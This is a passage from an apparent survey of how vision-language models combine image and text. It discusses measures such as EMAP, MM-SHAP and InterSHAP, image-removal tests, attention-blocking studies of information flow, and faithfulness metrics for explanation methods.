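On the larger sentiment task, the model with interactions beat the linear model by 4.8 points, but it lost only 0.2 points when EMAP removed the interactions between image and text. Nearly all of its advantage must have come from handling each input better on its own. A higher score than a linear model's is therefore not enough to show that a model combines image and text.

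On the two question-answering benchmarks, VQA 2.0 and GQA, removing interactions lowered LXMERT's accuracy by 30 and 19 points. Its remaining accuracy was still well above the score for always giving the most common answer (23.4% and 18.1%). It was close to the results of older models that read only the question (44.3% and 41.1%, on the full test sets), so much of it probably came from the language prior.

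These results describe models from 2020. Hessel and Lee note that EMAP measures what a particular model does on a particular dataset. They suggest that their models may have been too weak, or trained on too little data, to learn interactions that the posts contain.

An additive model can also answer some questions that need both inputs. Suppose the question "What fruit is in the bowl?" raises the score of every fruit word, and the photograph of the café table raises the scores of "lemons", "mug", "red" and "yellow". The sum is highest for "lemons", which is correct, although neither input was enough alone and neither changed the effect of the other. The same model fails on "What colour is the mug?", because the photograph raises the scores of both "red" and "yellow" and nothing connects "red" with the mug.

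Hessel and Lee found that with one yes/no feature from each input, additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no rules, all except "exactly one" and "both or neither". With three features from each, they sampled over five million random rules and found none that an additive model could reproduce perfectly. So if accuracy is unchanged after EMAP, the model's score may still have contained interaction, but not enough answers depended on it to matter.

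### Shares of image and text

Another approach measures how much of the output comes from each input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended their earlier measure, MM-SHAP, to decoder models. They compute a Shapley value φ for every word token and image patch, which is the average change in the output's probability when that input joins a random set of others. The text share is then

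text share = sum of |φ| over text tokens / sum of |φ| over all tokens,

and the image share is the rest. For an answer of several tokens, they compute the values for each one, scale them so that their absolute values add up to 1, and average. They also cut the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens (36 in most cases), so that a long text doesn't win by numbers alone.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 billion parameters each. Each figure comes from 100 questions. "GQA balanced" is a version of GQA with weaker language priors.

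| Model | Accuracy on VQA | Text share, VQA | Text share, GQA | Text share, GQA balanced | Text share when explaining the answer, VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 86% | 84% | 83% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these models rely heavily on text. The image share rises when the model explains its answer in words (from 3% to 31% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral), so it also depends on which output one analyzes.

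A text share of 90% doesn't mean that the language prior supplies 90% of the answer. If it did, the balanced version of GQA should have a much lower text share, but the difference is four points at most. The clearest counterexample is a task in which the models chose between a correct caption and one that didn't fit the picture. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral got 100% right with a text share of 96%. Unless the wrong captions were odd in themselves, the model could not have chosen correctly from the text alone, so its answers depended on the image even though the image's share was only 4%.

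This can happen because of how Shapley values are calculated. If an answer needs nine words and one patch, and fails when any of them is missing, all ten get the same value. The text share is then 90%, even though covering the patch destroys the answer. Real prompts contain many such words, including instructions and answer options that make the model reply in the right format.

### InterSHAP: the share of the interaction

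Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, measure the interaction instead. Their InterSHAP treats the whole image as one player and the whole text as another, and applies the Shapley interaction index to the two. With only two players, the formula becomes simple. If D is the four-term difference for the whole image and the whole text, then

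InterSHAP = |D| / (|effect of the image alone| + |effect of the text alone| + |D|).

In the earlier invented example of synergy, the scores were 0.1 with neither input, 0.2 with either alone and 0.9 with both. D is 0.6 and each input alone adds 0.1, so InterSHAP is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. In the additive case it is 0. In the redundant case, the scores are 0.1 with neither input and 0.9 otherwise, so InterSHAP is 0.8/2.4, or 33%. D is negative in the redundant case, but InterSHAP uses its absolute value, so a middling InterSHAP can come from redundancy as well as synergy.

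Wenderoth and colleagues checked InterSHAP on artificial data with known structure. It was 99.7% for a rule that required both inputs and 0% for a rule that required only one. For a small neural network trained on redundant data, it was 38.6%, close to the 33% in the simple example. For the same kind of network trained on random data, it was 57.8%, although there was nothing to learn. EMAP's estimate on the random data was close to zero because EMAP counts an interaction only if it improves predictions, while InterSHAP counts any interaction in the output.

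InterSHAP uses probabilities, so it can also report an interaction that comes only from the curve that turns logits into probabilities. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies the measure to tumour slides and gene activity, and avoids a similar problem by using the logarithm of the predicted risk.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on medical data without images, but *InfMasking* (2026) reports InterSHAP scores for image-and-text models trained on two collections of memes, MUTE and MAMI. The scores averaged 0.25% on MUTE and 3.81% on MAMI, and a training method meant to encourage synergy raised them to 8.91% and 6.73%. By this measure, the models still combined image and text almost additively, much like the models of social media posts tested with EMAP in 2020. But InterSHAP averages over the dataset before taking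 absolute values, so an interaction of +0.4 in half the cases and −0.4 in the other half would count as zero.

### Answering without the image

The most common test on recent models is to leave the image out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

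This percentage is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, and it isn't corrected for guessing. If a model scores 80% with images and 60% without on questions with four options, the ratio is 75%. Random guessing would get 25% right without images, which gives a ratio of 31%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the model keeps 35 of its 55 points without images, or 64%. That is still a lot, but the published ratios overstate what the text contributes, especially when questions have few options.

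Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every commercial model tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in how the questions and options were written, which a radiologist would have no reason to know. The result is better evidence of how much information the benchmark's text contains than of how other models answer the questions.

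Leaving out the image also doesn't give a neutral baseline. When the image was left out without warning, the models confidently described details of a picture in over 60% of cases on average. Under the instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did so in 90–100% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times for a diagnosis from each of several kinds of nonexistent scan or photograph, and it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result. When the models were told that the image was missing and asked to guess, their accuracy fell markedly. Estimates of what the text can do alone therefore depend on how the prompt is worded.

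*Seeing without Looking* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. It asked LLaVA 300 yes/no questions, and accuracy fell from 94% with the image to 50% without it. Without an image, the model answered "no" every time rather than guessing, and "no" was correct for half the questions. With part of each picture blacked out, accuracy fell only to 88%, or to 78% with heavier masking.

Pooling several models raises the numbers further. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions without the image. For 46% of the questions, at least one of the five answered correctly. This figure is useful for finding suspicious questions, but it doesn't estimate how often any one model can answer without the image. Five models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the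 time.

### A small share, a small interaction and redundancy

A small image share, a small interaction and a harmless removal of the image are different findings, though people often treat them as the same. Four invented cases show how they differ. In each, the probability of the correct answer is 0.9 if the model has the information required to answer and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| What the model needs | Image share | InterSHAP | Probability lost without the image |
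|---|---|---|---|
| Nine words and one patch, all together | 10% | 100% | 0.8 |
| One patch, whatever the text | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Either one word or one patch | 50% | 33% | 0 |
| One word, whatever the image | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The image share can be small even when the answer depends entirely on the image, as in the case with nine words. The interaction can also be small because the image alone determines the answer, as when one patch is enough. If removing the image changes nothing, the model may be relying on its language prior, or the image and the text may provide the same information.

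Asadi and colleagues write that a system whose outputs don't shift when the image disappears is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image. That is true of a model that needs only a word from the text, but it is too strong for a model that can use either a word or an image patch. Such a model may get the answer from the image when there is one and fall back on the text when there isn't.

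Replacing the image with one that shows something else can reveal whether a model is reading the picture or following its prior. Asked the color of the banana in a photograph of a green one, a model that reads the picture should answer "green", while one that follows its prior still answers "yellow". Sim and colleagues describe the Perceptual Score, which applies this idea to a whole dataset by shuffling the images among the test questions and measuring how far accuracy drops.

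Shuffling images and removing them measure different things, so the resulting drops in accuracy are not comparable. Removal shows how well the model answers from the text alone, while shuffling shows how far it follows the image it is given. Suppose a model gets 70% of two-option questions right from the text alone and 90% with the right picture. Removing the picture lowers its accuracy by 20 points. If the model relies on a shuffled picture that has nothing to do with the question, its accuracy may fall to 50%, a drop of 40 points. When neither test changes accuracy, as with SlideChat and its microscope slides, the case that the image played little part is much stronger.

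### Single cases and balanced benchmarks

Those who want maps or pairs can fairly reply that an average over a dataset is a poor guide to the question in front of the user. Wenderoth and colleagues found an example in their own data, where a model classified blood-forming cells from their RNA and proteins. InterSHAP was 1.9% overall, but for one rare type, with 97 cells out of 7,132, the interaction accounted for 0.45 of the roughly 0.52 rise in predicted probability. The overall score hid this because the common cell types needed only RNA.

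EMAP can also identify individual cases where it changes the model's answer. In the Twitter task about whether the image adds meaning, it changed 14.5% of the labels, although the F1 score fell by only 2.4 points. One post had a photograph of a dog with eyebrows, and Hessel and Lee think the eyebrows might be hard to notice without the caption. If so, this is a case of text changing which region matters. They warn against reading much into single examples. The warning is justified, because retraining the same model from a different random start changed about a quarter of the labels on this task.

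Models do combine image and text when the questions require it. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) wrote its questions from the images and found no sizable group that models could answer from the text alone. Six open models lost 34 to 61 percentage points when the image was missing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without the image passed only 4 of 522 visual tasks on all three attempts, though it passed 67 at least once. In one lucky guess, it answered that a rower had passed behind another boat, then gave a different answer on the next two attempts. Anyone who counts questions as answerable from text after a single attempt will include many such guesses.

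Such losses show that the models needed the image, but a model that only added up separate scores for "fruit words" and "things in the picture" would also lose accuracy without it. LXMERT's 30-point drop under EMAP on VQA 2.0 is better evidence that a model combines text and image, because EMAP keeps their separate contributions and removes only the interaction between them. VQA 2.0 pairs the same question with different pictures that have different answers, so guessing from the question alone is of limited use. The result is six years old and comes from a much smaller model than today's. Repeating it on a current decoder model would take a lot of compute but is feasible if the model is open.

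Checking a single question takes far less computation. Three runs are enough to tell whether the answer depends on the picture: one with the photograph, one without it, and one with a photograph that should change the answer.

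## The fourth view: follow the question inside the model

A pairwise explanation can show that the word "mug" and the mug patch interact, but not where in the model they do so. In a decoder model, an early layer might copy the mug's colour from the patch to the word's position, and a later layer might copy it from there to the answer position, where the model produces its answer. Or information about which object the question names might move from the word's position to the answer position, which then gets the colour directly from the patch. Covering the patch and removing the word could give the same four-term difference in both cases.

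Supporters of the fourth view intervene inside the model to find out which route the information takes. The route matters when the model makes a mistake. If the patch's vector doesn't contain the colour, a sharper picture might help. If the vector contains the colour but that information doesn't reach any later token, a sharper picture won't help, but a different prompt might.

### Why the order of image and question matters

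Most decoder models use causal attention, which means that a token can take in information only from itself and from earlier tokens. In each layer, the vector at position i changes as follows:

new vector = old vector + attention over positions 1 to i + a step that uses position i alone.

When the image comes before the question, the patch vectors at every layer are the same whatever the question is. They contain nothing from the question before the first layer, and each layer combines a patch's vector only with vectors earlier in the sequence, which contain nothing from the question either.

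The question can still change how later tokens read the patches. An attention weight depends on the match between a query, computed from the token that reads, and a key, computed from the token it reads from. In a simplified example, the mug patch has the key (1, 0) and the bowl patch has (0, 1). The word "mug" has the query (2, 0), so its match is 2 with the mug and 0 with the bowl, giving weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The word "bowl" has the query (0, 2), which reverses the weights. Similarly, in CLIP the patch shares stay fixed and only the caption embedding that multiplies them changes. A decoder model, however, repeats the reading in every layer.

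If the question comes first, the image patches can attend to it and their vectors can change, provided the model's design allows that attention. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a model that adds attention in both directions only between image tokens, so they still can't attend to a question that comes after the image. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) proposes attention in both directions between image and text, which lets image tokens attend to a later question. In *DeepSpeed-VisualChat* (2023), image tokens attend only to themselves, so even a question placed first can't change them.

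| Design | Can a question after the image change the image tokens? | Can a question before the image change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | No | Yes |
| Two-way attention among image tokens only | No | Yes |
| Image tokens attend only to themselves | No | No |
| Image tokens attend to all the text | Yes | Yes |
| The image module receives the instruction | Yes | Yes |

InstructBLIP uses the last design. Its image module takes the instruction as input while extracting the image tokens, so the tokens already depend on the question when the language model receives them. The argument about order also doesn't apply to cross-attention models, which connect text and image through separate layers instead of one sequence. Some of these, such as LXMERT, pass information in both directions, while others pass it only from image to text.

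### Question first or image first

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* found that four of five open models did worse when they got the question before the image, although getting the question first might be expected to help. The table shows the results on NaturalBench, which counts a group of related questions as correct only if every answer is right.

| Model | Question first | Image first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% |
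| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" every time when the question came first. Gemma is the only one of the five models with two-way attention among image tokens, but it is also the largest, so either difference could explain why order didn't matter for it.

The researchers propose that the question changes the patches, but that the answer position then attends little to the question because hundreds of image tokens lie between them. To test this, they blocked the answer position's attention to the question or to the image in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. With the image first, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking the question had no significant effect, while blocking the image lowered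 accuracy by 9.6 points. Blocking the same number of random text tokens made no significant difference in either case.

This is good evidence that order changes the route to the answer, but weaker evidence that the route explains the loss of accuracy, because there was hardly any loss in this experiment. On the 250 yes/no questions, the model scored 57.6% with the question first and 58.8% with the image first, and neither score is far above guessing.

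Another experiment placed the question on both sides of the image. The first copy changes the patches exactly as in the question-first order, and the second is close to the answer. If the changed patches were more useful, this prompt should score higher than the image-first order. On NaturalBench it scored 35.0%, against 35.1% for image first. On free-form questions it scored slightly lower (82.1% against 83.4%), and on Winoground, which tests captions that use the same words in a different order, it scored higher (37.5% against 31.8%). The gain on Winoground might come from the changed patches or from the question appearing twice. Putting both copies after the image, where they can't affect the patches, would distinguish these explanations.

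Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, also found that putting the image first worked better, on three models and three benchmarks. They used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. They traced the difference in performance to a narrow group of middle layers, where the vectors for the two orders diverge sharply.

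The order of image and text also affects multiple-choice decisions. In *Where the Image Sits* (2026), which reads a model's choice directly from the probabilities of the option labels, moving the image from the start of the prompt to the end changed 41.0% of decisions. Accuracy fell by 18.6 points overall but rose on some datasets, so the finding that order changes decisions is firmer than the finding that it lowers accuracy. A heat map for a question therefore describes the model's behaviour only for the order used in the prompt.

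### Blocking attention one route at a time

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Attention blocking uses this to find the route from image to answer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied it in these steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability p₁ of its answer.
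2. Choose the tokens that send information, the tokens that receive it, and a window of nine neighbouring layers.
3. In those layers, set the match between receiver and sender to −∞, which makes the attention weight zero.
4. Record the probability p₂ of the same answer and compute the relative change, (p₂ − p₁)/p₁.
5. Move the window and repeat.

They used six types of question from GQA, with about 920 questions per type, and kept only questions the model answered correctly. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

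| Blocked route | Layers where the effect is largest | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0–4 | About −60% on average |
| Image to question | Around 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for two |
| Question to answer position | Middle layers | Up to about −30% for questions that offer two attributes |
| Image to answer position | – | Little, except a slight drop for open questions |

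Most of the image information therefore reaches the answer through the question's tokens. Zhang and colleagues then split the patches into those inside and outside the boxes around the objects in the question. Blocking the patches outside the boxes caused most of the drop in the lowest layers, and blocking those inside caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the question's tokens first take in general information about the whole picture and later details of the relevant objects.

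They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to vectors from earlier layers. The correct answer appeared at the answer position in the middle layers, soon after the object's details had reached the question's tokens. It was in lower case at first, and later layers capitalized the first letter.

The step around layer 10 is the best candidate for where the question selects a region, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the objects mentioned in the question may also be prominent ones that the model would read whatever the question was. A better test would take the two questions with the answer "red", about the mug and the napkin, and block each object's patches under both questions. If the question selects the region, blocking an object should matter mainly for the question about that object.

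Blocking one source of attention also strengthens the others, because attention weights add up to 1. If a token gives 0.5 of its attention to the question, 0.2 to the image and 0.3 to other text, blocking the question raises the image's share to 0.4 and the other text's to 0.6. Part of a drop in probability may come from this distortion. Blocking random tokens, as *Ask Twice, Look Twice* does, is a useful check.

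Other studies found a similar route. In *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), blocking video and sound from the question's tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caused large drops in the middle layers, while blocking them from the answer position caused almost none. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that most image information enters the text tokens in the early layers, and that image tokens mainly exchange information with one another in deeper layers.

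This route makes it harder to measure inside the model how much the text contributes. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) applied partial information decomposition to each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Information unique to the image side declined with depth, while information unique to the language side rose steeply in late layers and dominated at the end. The paper suggests that image information moves into the text tokens and then counts as language. If so, a late layer can appear to rely almost entirely on text even though the answer came from the image.

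### Removing an object's tokens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested where information about an object is stored. They replaced selected image tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other pictures and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The average numbers of object tokens apply to the first two tests.

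| Replaced tokens | Number | Describing the image | "Is there a …?" | Questions such as "What is on the bed?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Ranked highest by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

According to the paper's summary, accuracy drops by over 70% without the object's tokens, but in this model it dropped that much only when the researchers also replaced the adjacent tokens. Information about an object evidently spreads at least one patch beyond its outline, so a heat map of internal vectors can be slightly misplaced even when the method is correct.

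Two details of the experiment limit how far the numbers apply. Neo and colleagues used only pictures in which the model failed to identify the object after they covered it with noise. This rules out guesses from the surroundings but also makes objects look more necessary than they are in ordinary pictures. They selected 4,318 pictures, but the percentages in the first two tests are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so these results may come from only about 40 of them.

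The task also affects how much an object's tokens matter. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing these tokens in three models reduced localization accuracy to below 10%, but the models still classified the object correctly in 20–30% of cases. The two tasks have different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but it shows that models can infer what an object is from its surroundings more easily than where it is.

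Neo and colleagues also blocked attention, but they conclude that information about the object passes directly from its tokens to the answer position. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the object tokens and adjacent tokens in layers 15–24, performance fell to 82% of its original level. Blocking this attention in all layers lowered it to 67%.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Performance was still 67% with the direct route blocked, so much of the information took another route, and the experiment left the route through the question's tokens open. The type of question may also matter. Many of the GQA questions contain the correct answer, as in "wood or metal?", so the model only has to choose between words in the question. For an open question such as "What is on the bed?", the answer has to come from the picture. Zhang and colleagues found a slight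 direct effect only for their open questions, which fits this explanation.

### How long the image tokens matter

If the question's tokens take in the image information early, the model might not need the image tokens in later layers. *From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) tested this by discarding all image tokens from a chosen layer onwards. In LLaVA-1.5, discarding them no longer affected accuracy from layer 12 on ScienceQA, layer 18 on TextVQA and layer 24 on POPE. The paper calls this point the cliff layer.

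Even if image tokens don't affect the answer in deeper layers, as they claim, the answer may still depend on the photograph through information that has already moved into the text. The early drop-off on ScienceQA may also have little to do with how the model processes images, because discarding nearly all the image tokens before they reach the language model barely lowers accuracy on that benchmark.

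How long a model needs the image tokens also depends on the length of the answer. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that models can lose the image tokens early and still produce a one-word answer, but that longer outputs such as captions need them in deeper layers. A caption mentions many objects, and the details its later words will need aren't settled when the model starts writing. Cliff layers measured on short answers are therefore poor predictors of those for long answers.

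### What attention weights can show

The blocking experiments show that an attention weight can be a poor guide to what the model uses. In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, image tokens received less than 2% of the answer's attention after the third layer, yet discarding them affected accuracy until layer 12 or later. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, by contrast, the answer position gave the image up to 9.4% of its attention when the image came first, but blocking that attention did not affect accuracy, though attention and the effect of blocking were measured on different sets of questions.

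One reason is that some tokens, called attention sinks, attract attention whatever the prompt is. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no other token has relevant information, the attention has to go somewhere, often to the start of the sequence. *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) found that the first five tokens received far more attention than the others in every layer. Image patches can also act as sinks, and the relative attention in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* removes a sink only if the sink attracts the same attention under the question and the generic instruction.

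An attention weight also doesn't measure how much a token contributes to the output. Suppose the window patch has a weight of 0.5 and its vector, before weighting, would add 0.1 to the score for "red", while the mug patch has a weight of 0.1 and its vector would add 2. After weighting, the window adds 0.05 and the mug adds 0.2, although the attention map highlights the window.

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed such products for every layer and attention head and added them up. They tested the maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 captioned photographs, on a scale where the original picture scores 100 and a blank one 0. Deleting the 15% of pixels with the highest values lowered the score to 59.5 with their maps and 78.9 with raw attention. Restoring the top 30% of pixels to a blank picture raised it to 45.2 with their maps and 16.0 with raw attention.

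Their method counts only what each patch adds directly to the output, and they cite earlier work that found indirect contributions to be minor. That assumption conflicts with the blocking experiments on short questions, where most of the image information reached the answer through the question's tokens. It may be safer for captions. A form of relevance propagation that includes indirect routes scored 64.2 on the same deletion test and 45.7 on the insertion test, so leaving them out did little harm there.

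### Right region, wrong answer

Even a correct map of where a model attends doesn't show what it detected there. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to describe the differences in 3,000 pairs of pictures, where an object had a different colour or position or was missing from one picture. They then compared the descriptions with attention maps. In some examples, attention missed the changed region and the model apparently guessed. In others, attention was on the right region but the description gave the wrong attribute.

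Lv and colleagues describe the second kind of mistake as a made-up explanation that overrides what the model saw, but the maps don't show this. The model may have attended to the object and still failed to identify its colour. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* found that attention often reached the right region even when the answer was wrong. Training a classifier to read the colour from the patch's vector would help distinguish between these explanations. If the vector contained the correct colour, the mistake must have happened later.

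They also link mistakes to a steady fall in attention to the image as a model writes out its reasoning. The fall could cause the mistakes, but attention would also fall if the necessary information had already moved into the text. An intervention would settle which is true, such as keeping attention to the image constant and checking whether the description improves.

Another test asked whether two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. In the three commercial models, contradictory answers became more common as the change got harder to see, rising from 5.0% to 22.8% for GPT-4o. Lv and colleagues suggest that models guess or rely on language priors when they can't detect the difference. But the rate fell in several open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it dropped from 23.0% to 12.2%. A model that answers "same" whenever it misses a difference would be wrong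 without contradicting itself, so this rate is a poor measure of whether a model uses the picture.

### Circuits and shared concepts

A circuit is a small set of connected components inside a model that carries out a particular task. Agarwal argued in 2025 that methods for finding circuits in language models do not carry over to models with several kinds of input. This looks too strong as a claim about the basic tools. Attention blocking, activation patching and the logit lens all come from research on text-only models and have produced results in vision-language models.

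Some tools work less well on images. When Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to patches on large objects, an average of 23.7% of the patches matched the object's name in the best layer of LLaVA-1.5, but only 6.5% did in Qwen2-VL-2B. The lens can show that a patch contains information about a mug, but that information may be present even when the lens doesn't produce the word "mug".

*CircuitProbe* (2025) extended circuit analysis to models that take video. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, replacing 573 tokens on the relevant objects lowered accuracy on open questions by 92.6%, while replacing 900 random tokens lowered it by 10.7%. These results show where the evidence enters the model, but a full circuit would also have to identify the components that process it and show that they are enough to produce the answer. Most of the work described here blocks whole groups of tokens across several layers,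 so Agarwal's doubt remains reasonable for detailed circuits that explain a single answer.

Researchers can also look for concepts that words and patches share. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned dictionary. If the same feature is active on the word "mug" and on the patches that show the mug, it connects the two inside the model. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, which uses such a dictionary to connect a prediction to the training examples that influenced it.

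MOSAIC first trains one dictionary on both image and text vectors, with penalties that keep each feature to a few connected regions. It then estimates how giving a training example more weight would change the model's error on the prediction. Finally, it divides this influence among the features active in the training example, and among the phrases and image regions where they are active.

On GQA, removing the 256 features with the most influence changed 38.3% of a Gemma model's answers, while removing the 256 with the highest activation changed 8.3%. The features also became more local. In a Qwen model, the share of patches on which a feature is active fell from 0.688 to 0.120. This result is less informative than the first because the training penalises features that spread over many regions.

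MOSAIC is further evidence against a broad version of Agarwal's claim, but it doesn't yet show how a question selects a region, because the phrases and regions it identifies are in the training examples, not in the photograph the user asks about. For the café table, it might find a training picture of a red mug that helped the model learn to answer "red", without showing whether the model used the mug or the napkin this time. It also matches each phrase to the region that receives the most attention from it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that attention need not be a faithful explanation and use it only for this matching, but a wrong match could still cause the dictionary to connect a word with the wrong part of the picture.

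## How to test an explanation when the text can replace the image

Explanations from these four views often disagree, and looking convincing is no reason to prefer one. Researchers usually compare them with the deletion and insertion tests, which leave the text intact. But when the text alone is enough for the model to give the same answer, both tests give a correct map the same score as a random one.

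### Why the curves go flat

Suppose the question about the café table now includes an extra sentence: "The red mug is on the left. What colour is the mug?" The model can now get "red" from either the photograph or the sentence. For simplicity, assume the probability of "red" is 1 if the model has at least one of these sources and 0 if it has neither.

A correct map, which ranks the mug first, gets the same deletion and insertion scores as a random map. In the deletion test, the sentence remains when the mug is covered, so the probability stays at 1 even after the whole photograph is removed. The area under the deletion curve is therefore 1, the worst possible score. The insertion test starts with the complete text and no photograph, so the probability is 1 throughout and the area is also 1, which is the best possible score on that test.

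Ky and colleagues make this argument against image-only tests and illustrate it with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They treat the box a person drew around the racket as a perfect explanation, and the deletion curve for it stays nearly flat.

The racket example is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because the box shows where the racket is but not whether the model used it. If the model answered from its language prior alone, a map that marks the racket is wrong, and the test correctly gives it no credit. If either the language prior or the image would have been enough, the model may still have used the racket without needing it. The deletion curve looks the same in both cases.

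Flat curves may be common, since Lv and colleagues report that hiding up to 75% of the visual evidence lowered accuracy only slightly. But an answer that stays the same without any image can still change when only part of the image is removed. In *AnswerMap*'s tests on TextVQA, deleting the highlighted region changed 21–31% of such answers across four models, compared with 0–6% for a random region.

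A simple precaution is to remove the whole image first and run the deletion test only on questions whose answers change. This avoids most flat curves, but it leaves explanations of the answers to the other questions untested.

### Removing words and regions together

Ky and colleagues propose a metric for this purpose, called synergistic faithfulness. It needs an explanation that ranks words as well as regions. Let I_k be the top-ranked share k of the regions and T_k the top-ranked share k of the words. The deletion part removes the regions, the words and both together, and takes the four-term difference:

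syn_del(k) = f(I∖I_k, T∖T_k) − f(I∖I_k, T) − f(I, T∖T_k) + f(I, T).

The insertion part starts from the baseline image I0 and baseline text T0 and restores the same inputs:

syn_ins(k) = f(I0∪I_k, T0∪T_k) − f(I0∪I_k, T0) − f(I0, T0∪T_k) + f(I0, T0).

The final score averages both parts over all values of k from 0 to 1:

F_syn = ½ × [∫ syn_del(k) dk + ∫ syn_ins(k) dk].

Suppose a model is asked the plain question "What colour is the mug?" and gives "red" a probability of 1 if both the mug patch and the word "mug" are visible, and 0 otherwise. A correct explanation ranks that patch and word first. The difference is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 after the first deletion step and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after the first insertion step. The difference stays at 1 in later steps, so the explanation scores 1.

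With a random ranking, the difference stays at 0 until the program has removed or restored both inputs. On average this happens two thirds of the way through, so a random explanation scores about 1/3. An explanation that ranks both inputs near the top therefore scores higher, as intended.

In the experiments, f is the probability of the model's answer, so the choice of scale matters here too. The experiments hide image regions by blurring them heavily and hide words by replacing them with padding tokens.

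The program uses 11 values of k. Each requires six model runs, and one question took 11 seconds on average.

### AttnLRP, rollout and the other methods

Ky and colleagues applied the metric to LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL. (The main text names InternVL-3.5, but the appendix lists an InternVL2 checkpoint.) They took questions from RePOPE, CVBench and MMStar because these datasets were designed to limit language priors. They compared eight explanation methods and a random control.

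Attention rollout and AttnLRP are two of the three best methods. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each token could have reached the answer position. It uses no gradients, so it produces the same map whichever answer it is meant to explain. AttnLRP starts from the answer's score and distributes it backwards through the layers to the input tokens, with special rules for attention.

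The table shows synergistic faithfulness averaged over all models and datasets. The other columns show insertion minus deletion on MMStar, first with only regions removed and then with only words removed. A random ranking should score about zero. Relevance propagation is the method of Chefer and colleagues, which Ky and colleagues call Grad×Rollout.

| Method | Synergistic faithfulness | Regions, LLaVA | Regions, InternVL | Words, LLaVA | Words, InternVL |
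|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.372 | 0.308 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.150 | 0.212 | 0.118 | 0.046 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.159 | 0.333 | 0.347 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.003 | −0.036 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.103 |
| GradCAM | 0.084 | 0.010 | −0.016 | −0.044 | −0.057 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.081 | −0.051 | 0.067 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
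| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.026 | −0.038 | −0.040 | −0.031 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0.003 | −0.005 | 0.019 | 0.003 |

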